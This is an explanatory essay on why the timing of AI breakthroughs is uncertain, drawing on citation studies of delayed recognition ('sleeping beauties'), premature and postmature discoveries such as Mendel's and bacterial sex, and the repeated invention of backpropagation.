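# What delayed and simultaneous discoveries reveal about uncertainty in AI breakthrough timing

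## Why AI forecasts depend on when new ideas arrive

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) usually try to predict the year in which AI systems will match people at nearly all intellectual tasks, a level that most of the field calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). Progress towards AGI has come from companies buying more computing power to train ever larger systems, and from researchers finding better ways to build and train them. Forecasters can extrapolate from past purchases of computing power, but they have no data on ideas that nobody has had yet.

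Historians and sociologists of science have long studied when ideas arrive, mostly without considering AI. They have found that several people often make the same discovery independently at about the same time, but that other discoveries go unused for decades after publication. These findings have opposing implications for how long AI research might have to wait for an idea it lacks, if it lacks one.

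### Projecting computing power and projecting ideas

According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Google DeepMind, the computation a dollar buys has risen about 1.5-fold a year for six decades, and spending on AI hardware has risen about 2.5-fold a year for the past decade. Together, these imply growth of a little under fourfold a year, which is close to the actual growth of about fourfold a year in the computation used for the largest training runs. Lead times also help forecasters, because a data centre due to open in two years usually already has a site, a power supply and a budget.

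The forecasters at AI Futures (2025) think there is a significant chance that the growth will slow in the near future, as companies run into limits on chip production, investment or energy. But outsiders can see those limits approaching. For a trend in AI test scores, the forecasters use the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it already has. Applied to budgets, which have risen for a decade, that rule supports projecting several more years of growth, but not thirty.

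A conceptual advance is a new idea or method that lets AI systems do what more computing power and data alone would not. The standard example is the transformer, the 2017 network design that today's large language models are built on. A later example is letting a model reason at length before it answers, which improved performance without making the model larger. Genewein and colleagues point out that even in chess, brute-force search fails no matter how much computing power is available. The gains in chess programs came from better ways of choosing what to search.

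Progress from new ideas can also be measured as a trend. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen about threefold a year over the past decade, and they cite a more recent estimate of sixfold. Multiplying the lower figure by the growth in hardware and spending gives 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25, which they round down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". However, they attribute most of the efficiency gain to many small changes rather than to a few breakthroughs like the transformer. The total of many small events can be smooth even when each event is unpredictable, just as an insurer can estimate how many houses in a city will burn next year without knowing when a particular house will. The trend is therefore all a forecaster needs if steady small improvements are enough for AGI, but if AGI depends on one missing idea,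 the forecaster needs to know when that idea will arrive.

Suppose AGI requires an amount of computation that trends suggest will be available in 2030, and also one idea that nobody has found. A forecast of 2030 based on computation alone would be right if someone found the idea in 2028, but fifteen years too early if the idea took until 2045. More precise figures for spending on computation would not have revealed the error.

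*What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) lists four routes by which AI could advance beyond AGI: larger models and more data, paradigm shifts, better coordination among AI agents, and AI that improves AI. According to the longer paper by Genewein and colleagues, forecasters can fit a model to past data only for the first route, and predicting true paradigm shifts is "near impossible". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction, says that extrapolation in general assumes continuity and so cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, wondered in his part of the AI Futures post whether to model new paradigms "as a % chance per year" of changing the slope of the trend. The history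 of earlier discoveries is the obvious place to look for that percentage.

### Whether AGI still needs a conceptual advance

The timing of new ideas matters little if existing ideas are enough to reach AGI. Sarma and colleagues say that whether they are enough is arguably the central disagreement in AGI forecasting.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks AI is probably still missing something it needs to reach AGI. In October 2026 he expected AGI by 2028 or 2029, with several technical limits still to overcome, according to 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026). In an earlier interview with Big Technology, which Stellar Moments' *Demis Hassabis* (2026) dates to January, he said "maybe we need one or two more big breakthroughs", perhaps in continual learning, in memory, or in more efficient use of the text that a model can process at once. He also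 saw plenty of room for progress with known techniques. Anyone who expects AGI within three years and thinks it needs a breakthrough must also expect that breakthrough within three years.

Continual learning is the candidate mentioned most often. After training a language model, developers freeze its parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned. The model can use what a person tells it during a conversation, but it does not build up skill from one month's work to the next as an employee would. Further training on new material tends to damage what the model already knew, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. In June 2026, Genewein and colleagues described a "relatively broad consensus" that the current approach cannot reach AGI without additions. They listed continual learning, working memory, and robust decision-making in interactive environments among the missing abilities.

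Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), says in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind an algorithm that he and his colleagues already have. If he is right, the cure has already been discovered, but the rest of the field still needs to notice it.

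The best-known figure on this side of the dispute comes from a March 2025 survey by AAAI, a scientific society for AI. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports that 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because the survey is more than a year and a half old, a long time in this field. Also, a respondent who expected AGI to come from scaling plus a stream of modest improvements could have answered "unlikely" without expecting to need a breakthrough.

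The other side believes in roughly that combination of scale and modest improvement. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in January 2026 that models would perform at the level of Nobel laureates across several fields within one to two years. Sarma and colleagues class him as a "scaling maximalist" and describe the mechanism he has in mind as a loop in which systems that are good at programming and research help produce the next generation of systems. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* quotes a statement he made a year before that prediction, which listed millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars as requirements for such AI, but no missing idea.

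This position rests on scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's error rate and the computation and data that go into it. These have held over several orders of magnitude, and supporters see no principled reason for them to fail at any particular size. They expect artificially generated data to make up for a shortage of human text. The argument is weakest where it moves from error rate to general ability, because a scaling law predicts only how well a model will guess the next piece of text. The two sides disagree about how much of intelligence follows from that.

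Kokotajlo takes a position in between. In December 2025, he wrote that he was unimpressed by talk of limits because AI had overcome one supposed limit after another in the previous ten years. This is a fair point against confident pessimists, but it does not show that scale was responsible, since researchers got past some of those limits with new methods, such as having models reason before answering. He made exceptions for continual learning and data efficiency (people learn from far fewer examples than models do), where he thought models might still be far from human level. But he suggested that these gaps might not matter, because much larger versions of current systems could perhaps automate AI research anyway, using big collections of notes and frequent retraining in place of continual learning, and the missing paradigm shifts would follow soon after.

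Sarma and colleagues describe the opposite possibility, that current systems can neither reach AGI nor invent the designs that would. That claim is now hard to defend without qualification, because AI systems have constructed a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and found faster ways to multiply matrices, both of which Genewein and colleagues cite. But people had already posed those problems, and a missing idea in AI may answer a question that nobody has asked yet.

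The two camps disagree less than they appear to. Genewein and colleagues distinguish "evolutions" of the current paradigm, which large communities are already working on, from shifts to new architectures or training procedures, and they count continual learning as an evolution. Some evolutions would still be conceptual advances, because more computing power and data alone would not produce them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the missing advance is and how many people are already close to it. Sarma and colleagues expect the best evidence to come from training runs that cost $10 billion or more, and from whether the resulting models can handle tasks unlike anything in their training. Until that evidence is available, a careful forecaster has to estimate the probability that a new idea is needed and how long it might take to arrive.

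### Four dates in the history of an idea

"How long an idea takes" can mean several things, depending on where one starts and stops the clock. It helps to keep four dates apart:

- feasible, when the tools and background knowledge for the discovery first exist;
- found, when someone makes the discovery (in practice, usually, when they publish it);
- recognised, when other researchers see its importance;
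- in wide use, when it has become an ordinary part of the field's work.

The discovery delay is the time between when someone could first have found an idea and when someone does. The recognition delay is the time from the idea's first publication to its wide use or citation. It covers both a field noticing the idea and using it, because the historical record seldom shows a clear break between the two.

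Gregor Mendel's work on heredity is the classic case of a long recognition delay. Mendel, a friar in Brünn (now Brno), crossed pea plants and counted the offspring. He saw that a trait such as white flowers could vanish in one generation and return in about a quarter of the next, and he inferred that parents pass on separate units of heredity that do not blend. He presented the work in 1865 and published it in the local natural history society's journal in 1866, but biologists neglected it for about 35 years. *Postmature scientific discovery?* (Zuckerman and Lederberg, 1986) calls it the best-known example of a "premature" discovery, and explains that a field may ignore such work because the author or journal is obscure, the work fits poorly with accepted knowledge, or barriers separate the disciplines. Wide use took even longer, and biologists were still combining Mendel's genetics with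 Darwin's theory of evolution in the 1930s.

The delay in Mendel's discovery is much harder to estimate. Breeders had crossed peas long before him, and his work required little more than a garden, some skill at transferring pollen and a lot of counting. Someone could perhaps have done it decades earlier, but nobody knows in which year it first became possible.

Zuckerman, a sociologist, and Lederberg, a geneticist, coined the term "postmature" for a discovery that scientists could have made earlier with the methods they had, and whose meaning and implications they could have understood at the time. Their main example is Lederberg's own discovery, made with Edward Tatum in 1946, that bacteria can exchange genes, a form of sex. The experiment was technically feasible by 1908, 38 years earlier. Once Lederberg reached Tatum's laboratory, he had the result in about two months.

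The 38-year delay was mostly due to a lack of interest. Biologists had classed bacteria as "fission fungi", organisms that reproduce only by splitting, and they attributed any sign of variation to contaminated samples. Bacteriologists worked on disease and geneticists worked on larger organisms, so neither field took up the question. Luck also played a part. With the techniques of 1946, only about one in twenty strains of the bacterium *E. coli* would have shown the effect, so a researcher who had tried in 1908 could easily have picked the wrong strain and given up. The first feasible date for a discovery is much earlier than the date at which anyone should have expected it.

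The two delays also differ in how well anyone can know them. Zuckerman and Lederberg observe that prematurity is a matter of historical record, whereas postmaturity is "retrospective conjecture". A historian can look up when Mendel published and when others began to cite him, but can only conjecture that a later discovery was already possible in 1908. The conjecture is harder for AI because it concerns ideas that may not exist yet. If Sutton is right about continual learning, part of what looks like a discovery delay is a recognition delay that has already begun.

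Mendel's work was neglected for a third of a century, and then three botanists published similar results within a few months of one another in the spring of 1900. They were Hugo de Vries in the Netherlands, Carl Correns in Germany and Erich von Tschermak in Austria. Historians still argue over how much each had worked out before reading Mendel's paper, and over whether Tschermak had fully understood it.

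The rediscovery of Mendel's laws in 1900 suggests that biologists would probably have found them at about that time even without Mendel. If that pattern is normal, a forecaster would expect a missing idea in AI to appear soon after the field was ready for it, whoever was working on it. But Mendel's laws had been in print since 1866, and for decades almost nobody checked them, though any competent breeder could have. A forecaster who thought such delays were normal would have to allow for a long wait even when every tool is available, and for the chance that the needed paper already exists but has few readers.

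We can't learn which of the two patterns is usual from Mendel's case, because people remember it for being so strange. To find out, we have to count the ordinary cases.

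## How delayed recognition is measured and how common it is

Counting ordinary cases of delayed recognition became practical in the 1960s, when the American information scientist Eugene Garfield launched the Science Citation Index, a database of which papers cite which. If a paper is ignored for years and then heavily cited, researchers can measure the delay from the citation dates instead of reconstructing it from letters and memoirs. Citations can measure only delays in recognition, not delays in discovery.

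### From case histories to counts

Garfield began writing about delayed recognition in 1970, with a two-page note on whether biologists would have overlooked Mendel if the Science Citation Index had existed a century earlier. He asked readers of his magazine, *Current Contents*, to send in cases, then checked them against the citation data. *Forsaking your own* (Mir and Ausloos, 2025) counts 26 articles by him on the subject.

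Some of the neglected papers described well-known work. *More Delayed Recognition. Part 2. From Inhibin to Scanning Electron Microscopy* (Garfield, 1990) describes a method Thomas Anderson published in 1951 for preparing electron microscope specimens without losing their three-dimensional shape. Citations to the paper first passed ten a year in the nineteenth year after publication and peaked at 142 in 1975. Anderson recalled that "everyone knew about it" from the pictures he showed at meetings, but that few adopted it until scanning electron microscopes became practical. Scientists' memories of such delays can be wrong. Raymond Ahlquist thought his field had ignored his 1948 paper on adrenaline receptors for five years, but its citations stayed low for at least ten.

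Garfield classed a paper's recognition as delayed if it received at most ten citations a year at age ten and at least ten times as many at age twenty. He found that about 20 of the 750 most-cited papers in the index, or nearly 3%, met this definition. The definition is generous because it counts a paper with ten citations a year as not yet recognized, and most papers never reach that rate.

Anthony van Raan, who studies citations at Leiden University, gave these papers the name that stuck. A sleeping beauty is a paper that researchers barely cite for years and then cite heavily. Van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in science*, described each one with three measures:

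- length of sleep, the number of years with few citations after publication;
- depth of sleep, the average number of citations a year during that time, where "deep sleep" means at most one;
- intensity of awakening, the number of citations in the four years that follow.

He applied them to about 20 million articles from 1980 onwards, looking at sleeps of five to ten years and excluding self-citations. Of about a million articles published in 1988, 48 spent ten years in deep sleep and then received more than 20 citations in four years. Only one of the 48 received more than 40. The most extreme case in the study was a 1986 paper by the physicist Larry Romans on supergravity, a theory of gravity used in string theory. It received no citations for ten years, then 64 in the next four.

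From these counts, van Raan derived an equation for the number of sleeping beauties, N:

N ∝ s^(−2.7) × c^(2.5) × w^(−6.6)

Here s is the length of the sleep, c is the number of citations during the sleep, and w is the number of citations in the four years after it. Doubling s divides the number of papers by about 6.5 (2 to the power 2.7), and doubling w divides the number by nearly a hundred.

Most little-cited papers never wake, so the pool of sleeping papers shrinks slowly, and the falling count of awakenings means that a paper's chance of waking falls the longer it sleeps. This could happen even if a good idea's prospects don't fade with age, because the most useful papers probably wake first and leave a weaker group asleep.

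The later *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (van Raan and Winnink, 2019) covered 7.2 million medical papers and followed some of them for much longer. To qualify, a paper had to average at least five citations a year for five years after its sleep. Among papers from 1983 to 1987, 410 qualified after a sleep of five years, 144 after ten and 39 after fifteen. The count then levelled off, at 43 after twenty years and 41 after twenty-five. Some papers count at more than one length, and the threshold became easier to pass as the number of medical papers published each year grew from about 149,000 in 1980 to 407,000 in 2008. Even so, the levelling off is a reason not to rule out very long delays based on the steep early decline.

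### The beauty coefficient

Van Raan could have chosen different thresholds, and a paper that narrowly misses one does not count. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015) replaced the thresholds with a single score, the beauty coefficient B.

To calculate it, find the year in which a paper's citations peak, and draw a straight line from the number of citations in its year of publication up to that peak. For each year, subtract the actual citations from the height of the line, and divide the difference by the actual citations (or by one, if there were none). B is the sum of the results:

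B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), for t = 0, 1, …, m

ℓₜ = c₀ + (cₘ − c₀) × t / m

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t after publication, m is the peak year, and ℓₜ is the height of the line. A paper that peaks in its year of publication has B = 0 by definition.

Suppose two papers both peak at 10 citations in year 5. The first has no citations before then, while the second has 2 in each of years 1 to 4.

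| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the line | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | |
| First paper: citations | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | |
| First paper: contribution to B | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0 | **20** |
| Second paper: citations | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | |
| Second paper: contribution to B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | **6** |

Eight early citations reduce B from 20 to 6, because they bring the paper's citation counts closer to the line and increase the number each gap is divided by. A paper whose citations grow steadily up to the peak has B = 0, and one whose citations rise quickly and then level off has a negative B.

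Ke and colleagues define the awakening year as the year when the citation curve is furthest from the line. For both papers in the table, that is year 4, the final year before their citations jump.

B depends on both the height of a paper's citation peak and the time taken to reach it, so it doesn't measure waiting time alone. For a paper with no citations before its peak, the formula simplifies to the peak multiplied by (m − 1)/2, where m is the year of the peak. A peak of 50 citations in year 5 gives B = 100, and so does a peak of 10 in year 21. A forecaster who wants to know how many years ideas wait needs the awakening year, because a high B may mostly reflect how many citations the paper received at its peak.

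### Long sleeps and readers from other fields

Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22.4 million natural and social science papers published between 1900 and 2011. The values ranged continuously over several orders of magnitude, with no natural cut-off between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. The top 1% starts at B = 33.21. A paper with no citations before year 8 and a peak of 10 citations that year scores 35, so a paper can reach the top 1% without a very long delay or many citations.

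Some of these histories could be due to chance. Burrell (2005), in *Are "sleeping beauties" to be expected?*, pointed out that if citations arrive at random, a few papers will have a long quiet period followed by a burst, whatever their merits. Ke and colleagues tested a version of this idea by shuffling the citations among 384,649 physics papers, keeping each paper's total the same and never letting a paper cite a later one. The highest B in the shuffled data was 30, while a real 1951 paper on magnetism scored 1,722. They also simulated papers with many citations attracting still more, and the range of B was again much narrower than in the real data. Chance may explain many mild cases, but these models can't produce the extreme ones.

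Herbert Freundlich's 1906 study of how substances in solution stick to solids has the highest B, at 11,600, and an awakening year of 2002. Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data has the same awakening year, 101 years after publication. William Hummers and Richard Offeman's 1958 recipe for graphite oxide has an awakening year of 2007, shortly after graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick) became a major research topic. The top fifteen also include Einstein's 1935 paper with Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen on whether quantum mechanics is complete, which has an awakening year of 1994.

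The most extreme sleeping beauties usually received most of their citations from other fields. Of the 1,000 papers with the highest B, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from journals outside their own field, a much higher share than among lower-scoring papers. One of the top papers from the social sciences is Wayne Zachary's 1977 study of conflict in a small group. It went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until researchers developing ways to find communities in networks adopted its data on friendships within the group as a standard test.

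Part of this pattern may arise because B increases with the height of a paper's citation peak, and a paper used in several fields can reach a higher peak than one with a single small audience. The pattern still matters because an idea missing from AI may already be in print in journals that AI researchers don't read. A later section covers the history of neural networks, which includes several cases that can test this.

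### Whether delayed recognition is rare

Garfield came to doubt that delayed recognition was common. Glänzel and Garfield (2004), in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, reported that only 60 of the 450,000 papers in the 1980 edition of the Science Citation Index, or about 1.3 in every 10,000, had been neglected at first and highly cited later. They concluded that nearly all significant work is well cited within three to five years of publication. Ke and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that sleeping beauties are "far from exceptional."

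Most of this disagreement comes from different thresholds. *Better late than never?*, an earlier study by Glänzel, Schlemmer and Thijs, gives the details behind the 60 papers. The magazine article describes a quiet period of five years, but the 60 papers only had to receive at most one citation in three years. Only 16 passed the stricter test of at most two citations in five years. Both groups also needed at least 50 citations by 2000, and ten times the average for their journal. When the researchers instead required 100 citations and ignored the journal average, they found 77 papers in the same database with the three-year test and 29 with the five-year test.

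The number of sleeping beauties found depends on the thresholds used to define them. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, Van Raan (2015) applied 72 combinations of thresholds to physics papers and found none with the strictest and 3,994 with the loosest. Van Raan also counted 367 in engineering and computer science, the category closest to AI in these studies.

| Study | Quiet period | Later citations | Papers searched | Found | Per 10,000 |
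|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glänzel and colleagues | at most 2 in 5 years | at least 50, and 10 times the journal's average | 450,000 from 1980 | 16 | 0.4 |
| Van Raan | at most 1 a year for 10 years | more than 20 in 4 years | about 1,000,000 from 1988 | 48 | 0.5 |
| Glänzel and colleagues | at most 1 in 3 years | at least 50, and 10 times the journal's average | 450,000 from 1980 | 60 | 1.3 |
| Van Raan | at most 1 a year for 10 years | at least 5 a year for 10 years | 1.16 million little-cited papers in engineering and computer science | 367 | 3.2 |
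| Van Raan and Winnink | at most 1 a year for 5 years | at least 5 a year for 5 years | 4.3 million little-cited medical papers | 5,247 | 12 |
| Garfield | at most 10 a year at age 10 | 10 times as many at age 20 | the 750 most-cited papers | about 20 | about 270 |

Garfield's rate is so much higher partly because he searched only among famous papers. The other studies include many papers in their denominators that never became important, which makes any kind of success look rare. Of the 1980 papers, a quarter had more than 15 citations by 2000, but only 0.3% of those with no citations in their first five years did. Any particular uncited paper is therefore unlikely to succeed. But a forecaster who believes that some important idea will arrive needs to know how often important ideas are neglected for a long time first.

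Van Raan and Winnink found 343 medical papers from 2000 that slept for five years, about 0.12% of that year's medical papers. Of these, 57% later joined the most-cited tenth of medical papers from that year. So roughly 195 of the 29,000 or so papers in that tenth, about 0.7%, had slept for five years.

A looser definition gives a much larger share. In *Delayed Recognition of Novel Ideas*, Tao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the beauty coefficient to study 733,648 physics records and found significant delays in 33% of highly cited papers. They conclude that "most" high-impact research is delayed, which their own figure contradicts. It is believable that a third of important papers start slowly. The medical figure of under one in a hundred is a better estimate of the share that go almost unnoticed for five years or more.

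Whether a paper counts as a case of delayed recognition can depend on the definition. Mir and Ausloos examined the citations of Garfield's 1980 article on delayed recognition, the first in which he used that term. By van Raan's criteria, it slept for 28 years, until 2007, and then received 20 citations in four years. Its B is 159.55 or 144.62, depending on which of two equal peaks one uses, and either value is well inside the top 1%. But the article does not qualify by Garfield's own criteria, because he counted self-citations and 16 of its first 21 citations were his.

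### Whether new ideas wait longer

Conceptual advances might be neglected more often than the rates for all papers suggest. In physics, Tao and colleagues found that 59% of highly delayed papers were novel, compared with 38% of papers that were recognized immediately. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that researchers rarely cite together.

Kedrick, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Opening Knowledge Gaps Drives Scientific Progress*, tested the idea on 34 million papers from 1900 to 2020. They built a network of scientific concepts for each field, linking two concepts when a paper first dealt with both. Sometimes a new link closes a loop of concepts that have no links across the middle, and the researchers treat that empty middle as a gap in knowledge. In 1994, for example, Leonard Adleman used DNA molecules to solve a problem about finding a route through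 a network. Earlier work had connected DNA computing to such problems only through a chain of other concepts, and his paper closed the loop by linking the two directly.

Papers that opened a gap made up 0.84% of the total. After adjusting for field, year, team size and number of references, they had 6.1% fewer citations than papers that made no new link after five years, moved ahead after about eight, and had 31.4% more after twenty. One of them, published in 1991, introduced optical coherence tomography, which images tissue with light and took more than a decade to become standard in eye medicine.

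However, a 6% shortfall is small. If an ordinary paper had 50 citations after five years, the average gap-opening paper would have 47. Adleman's paper had 253 by then, and the Penn Treebank, a 1993 collection of grammatically labelled text that helped computational linguistics turn to statistics, had 280. Gap-opening papers did score higher than others on a sleeping-beauty index, so the slow starters among them matter, but what usually happens to a novel paper is closer to a small early shortfall in citations than to the long neglect of Mendel's work.

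Other studies find that novel papers have little early advantage. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (2025) cites a 2017 study by Wang and colleagues in which novel papers had no clear advantage in the short term but were more likely to become highly cited in the long term. *Triadic Novelty* (2025) reports no significant link between introducing a new topic and citations after five years. That result is consistent with delayed recognition, but also with new topics never attracting much interest.

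*Beyond Single-Dimension Novelty* (2026) used a language model to sort 15,322 papers from the journal *Nature Communications* by whether their theory, methods or results were new. Papers with only new results had significantly more citations than papers that were new in all three ways. The study interprets this as a sign that citations may undervalue broader novelty. But the journal dates only from 2010, so it is too early to say whether the papers that were new in all three ways will be recognized later or are just less useful.

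A paper's recognition may depend more on how fast its topic is changing than on how novel the paper is. In *Novelty and Impact of Economics Papers* (2025), papers in fast-changing topics were about 1.6 times as likely to become highly cited as papers in settled ones, a difference of more than ten percentage points. Being unlike other work added only 1.6 to 3.4 points. An unusual idea therefore has good prospects of early notice if many people are moving into its subject, but may otherwise have to wait until they do. AI as a whole is changing fast, but parts of it can be quiet for years.

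### What citation records leave out

Citations can make a recognition delay look longer than it was, because researchers often use an idea without citing the paper it came from. Pearson's 1901 paper is an early account of principal component analysis, a way of summarising many measurements with a few numbers. The paper drew relatively few citations until 2002, but statisticians had already used the method for decades. Many learned it from textbooks, or from Harold Hotelling, who developed it independently in the 1930s. Ke and colleagues also found high values of B for the papers behind Fisher's exact test and the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which were standard tools long before their citations peaked.

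Patents provide some direct evidence of this hidden use. Van Raan and Winnink found that patents cited 663 of their medical papers with five-year sleeps, and that patents first cited 313 of these while researchers were still ignoring them. The share of patent-cited papers with such an early citation rose from about a quarter in the 1980s to 70–80% in the 2000s. Some of that rise is probably an artefact, because the newest papers had less time to collect late patent citations. A patent citation also doesn't prove that an inventor used the paper, since patent examiners add references too.

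Later citations can be made to acknowledge the origin of a subject rather than to use the work. Since 2004, three quarters of the citations of Garfield's 1980 article have come from papers that also cite van Raan, presumably in many cases to give the history of the topic. *Influence Flowers of Academic Entities* (2019) traced recent citations of the Romans paper to papers in management science, biological engineering and marketing, which cited it as an example of a sleeping beauty rather than for its work on ten-dimensional supergravity.

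Even raw citation counts can be unreliable. Mir and Ausloos searched for citations of Garfield's article and found 45 in Scopus, 93 in Web of Science and 205 in Google Scholar. Web of Science had at one point credited the citations of 52 articles from his magazine to a single editorial about a new building. Random errors of this kind matter less in large studies, but one paper's B may depend heavily on the database used.

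Delays also look shorter or rarer than they are because recent papers have not had time for a long sleep. A study whose data end in 2011 cannot identify a paper from 2000 that will sleep for twenty years. Van Raan and Winnink could look for thirty-year sleeps only among papers from 1980 to 1982, and could compare recent decades only for short sleeps. The share of medical papers that slept for five years roughly doubled between the early 1980s and the late 1990s, then stopped rising, and by 2007 was about the same as twenty years earlier. They suspect that better access to papers ended the increase. Since much of the machine learning literature is very recent, its longest delays may not be visible yet.

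The most serious omission is ideas that nobody ever recognised. Ke and colleagues started with 35.2 million papers and left out the 12.8 million that had no citations. Most of those papers probably didn't merit any, but citation studies can't show how many contained a good idea. Averages for sleeping beauties cover only papers that were eventually recognised, so they leave out the longest waits.

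The Romans paper came close to being one of these. In 1995 the physicist Joseph Polchinski independently rediscovered the phenomenon Romans had described. A colleague then remembered the paper, probably because Romans had worked at the same institute in Santa Barbara, and Polchinski cited it. If the colleague had forgotten it, the paper might still have no citations, but string theorists would have had the idea anyway.

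## Why useful ideas in neural networks waited years for use

Citation records show how long an idea was delayed but seldom why, and a forecaster needs to know both. An idea that needs faster computers will probably come into use when computing gets cheap enough, and computing prices follow a trend. If an idea goes unused because nobody is interested in it, forecasters have no such trend to use. The history of neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units, includes both kinds of delay, often for the same idea.

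### Premature and postmature discoveries

In *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent asked whether calling a discovery "ahead of its time" means more than that people ignored it. He proposed that a discovery is premature if no series of simple logical steps connects its implications to accepted knowledge.

His main case was Oswald Avery's 1944 finding that DNA carries hereditary information in bacteria. Geneticists knew the work, but for eight years most of them could do little with it. At a 1950 symposium on the first fifty years of genetics, only one of twenty essayists gave it more than a passing reference. Chemists had long believed that DNA repeated the same four units in the same order, and such a molecule could not store information. By 1950 Erwin Chargaff had shown that the proportions of the four units differ between species.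 When Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found in 1952 that a virus infects bacteria mainly by injecting DNA, biologists accepted DNA's role within months. Better publicity for Avery would not have helped much, because the field still needed Chargaff's chemistry.

Stent thought scientists were usually right to ignore premature claims. One example from his own time was the claim that an extract from a trained animal's tissue could transfer its memories to another animal. Few neurophysiologists checked it, since nothing they knew about the brain could explain it, and those who tried found the experiments hard to repeat. A field that followed up every claim of this sort would waste most of its effort. Good and bad premature ideas look much alike until researchers learn enough to connect them to established knowledge, so a forecaster can't find the next advance just by looking through neglected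 papers.

A postmature discovery has the opposite problem, because everything needed to make it is available but nobody does. Zuckerman and Lederberg's example, bacterial sex, shows that the right tools are of little use if nobody asks the right question. They count the experiment as feasible by 1908, because a researcher named Browning was already using drug resistance to tell strains apart, an early version of the method Lederberg and Tatum used in 1946. In Delft, Martinus Beijerinck knew how to mark strains, followed the new plant genetics and rejected the dogma that bacteria never vary. But he too believed that bacteria reproduced only by splitting, so he never looked for another way.

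Avery's result raised the problem of how bacteria pass on genes, which made the question worth asking. Lederberg heard about the result as a student at Columbia and promptly read the paper. His example weakens Stent's account a little, because at least one reader was building on Avery's discovery within two years.

Other postmature discoveries come late because researchers put work that seems more urgent first. Linus Pauling said he could have found the alpha helix, a common shape in proteins, eleven years earlier with "a few hours of work". Risk also deters researchers. A failed search for bacterial sex would have proved nothing, so the project suited people whose careers didn't depend on its success. Lederberg was a medical student who needed no thesis, and Tatum had plenty of other projects under way. No forecaster in 1940 could have known that two such people would meet.

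### Backpropagation and its inventors

Neural networks usually have several layers of units. To train one, a programmer compares its output with the right answer and adjusts the connection strengths, or weights, to reduce the error. This is hard for the middle layers, because nobody knows what each unit's output should have been. Backpropagation solves this by working backwards from the error at the output, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed to it.

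In the notation of Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, each unit j adds up its weighted inputs to get a total, xⱼ, and converts it to an output, yⱼ. Once the program knows how the error E changes with the totals in one layer, it can work out the layer below:

∂E/∂yᵢ = Σⱼ (∂E/∂xⱼ) × wⱼᵢ

∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = (∂E/∂xⱼ) × yᵢ

Here wⱼᵢ is the weight on the connection from unit i to unit j. The first line computes unit i's share of the error. The second computes how changing the weight affects the error. The program then moves the weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error.

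Working backwards saves a lot of computing. Testing n weights by changing them one at a time takes n + 1 runs of the network. Griewank (2012) explains in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* that the backward method finds all n effects with a small fixed multiple of the computation needed for one run, however large n is. For functions that use only basic arithmetic, the multiple is three if one counts multiplications. A network with a million weights would therefore need the equivalent of a few runs instead of a million.

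Many people discovered this method, mostly independently. In *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), Jürgen Schmidhuber traces the underlying mathematics to engineers who worked on control problems in the early 1960s. Griewank describes a version from the mid-1960s in chemical engineering. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, had the idea in 1970 and used it to estimate how rounding errors build up in long calculations. He described it in a master's thesis in Finnish, published part of it in English in 1976, and heard little more about it until Griewank telephoned him in the late 1980s. Griewank had just rediscovered the method in the summer of 1987, a year after it became famous among neural network researchers.

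Paul Werbos, a doctoral student at Harvard, was probably the first to develop backpropagation for neural networks, in about 1971. Yuxi Liu's *backstory of backpropagation* tells the story from interviews with the people involved. Werbos was trying to express mathematically Freud's idea that emotional energy flows backwards along mental associations. He said in Mind Matters' *Dr. Paul Werbos* (2021) that he saw the method as one part of a larger design for an intelligent system. His committee doubted that it would work, and later called it too trivial for a Harvard thesis. He earned his doctorate in 1974 by applying it to political forecasting, in a dissertation whose title mentioned neither neural networks nor learning machines. Laveen Kanal, who worked on pattern recognition, borrowed a copy in 1975 and lost it among the papers on his desk. He later wondered whether he would have read it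 if it had had a different title.

David Rumelhart, a psychologist in San Diego, rediscovered backpropagation in 1982 without knowing of Werbos's work. Geoffrey Hinton told him it would not work, partly because it would get stuck at settings that no small change could improve. Hinton preferred Boltzmann machines, a kind of network based on statistical physics, and spent more than a year trying to make them perform well. When he gave up and asked his students to program backpropagation, none of them would, so he did it himself in a weekend. The 1986 paper credits David Parker and Yann LeCun with independent versions.

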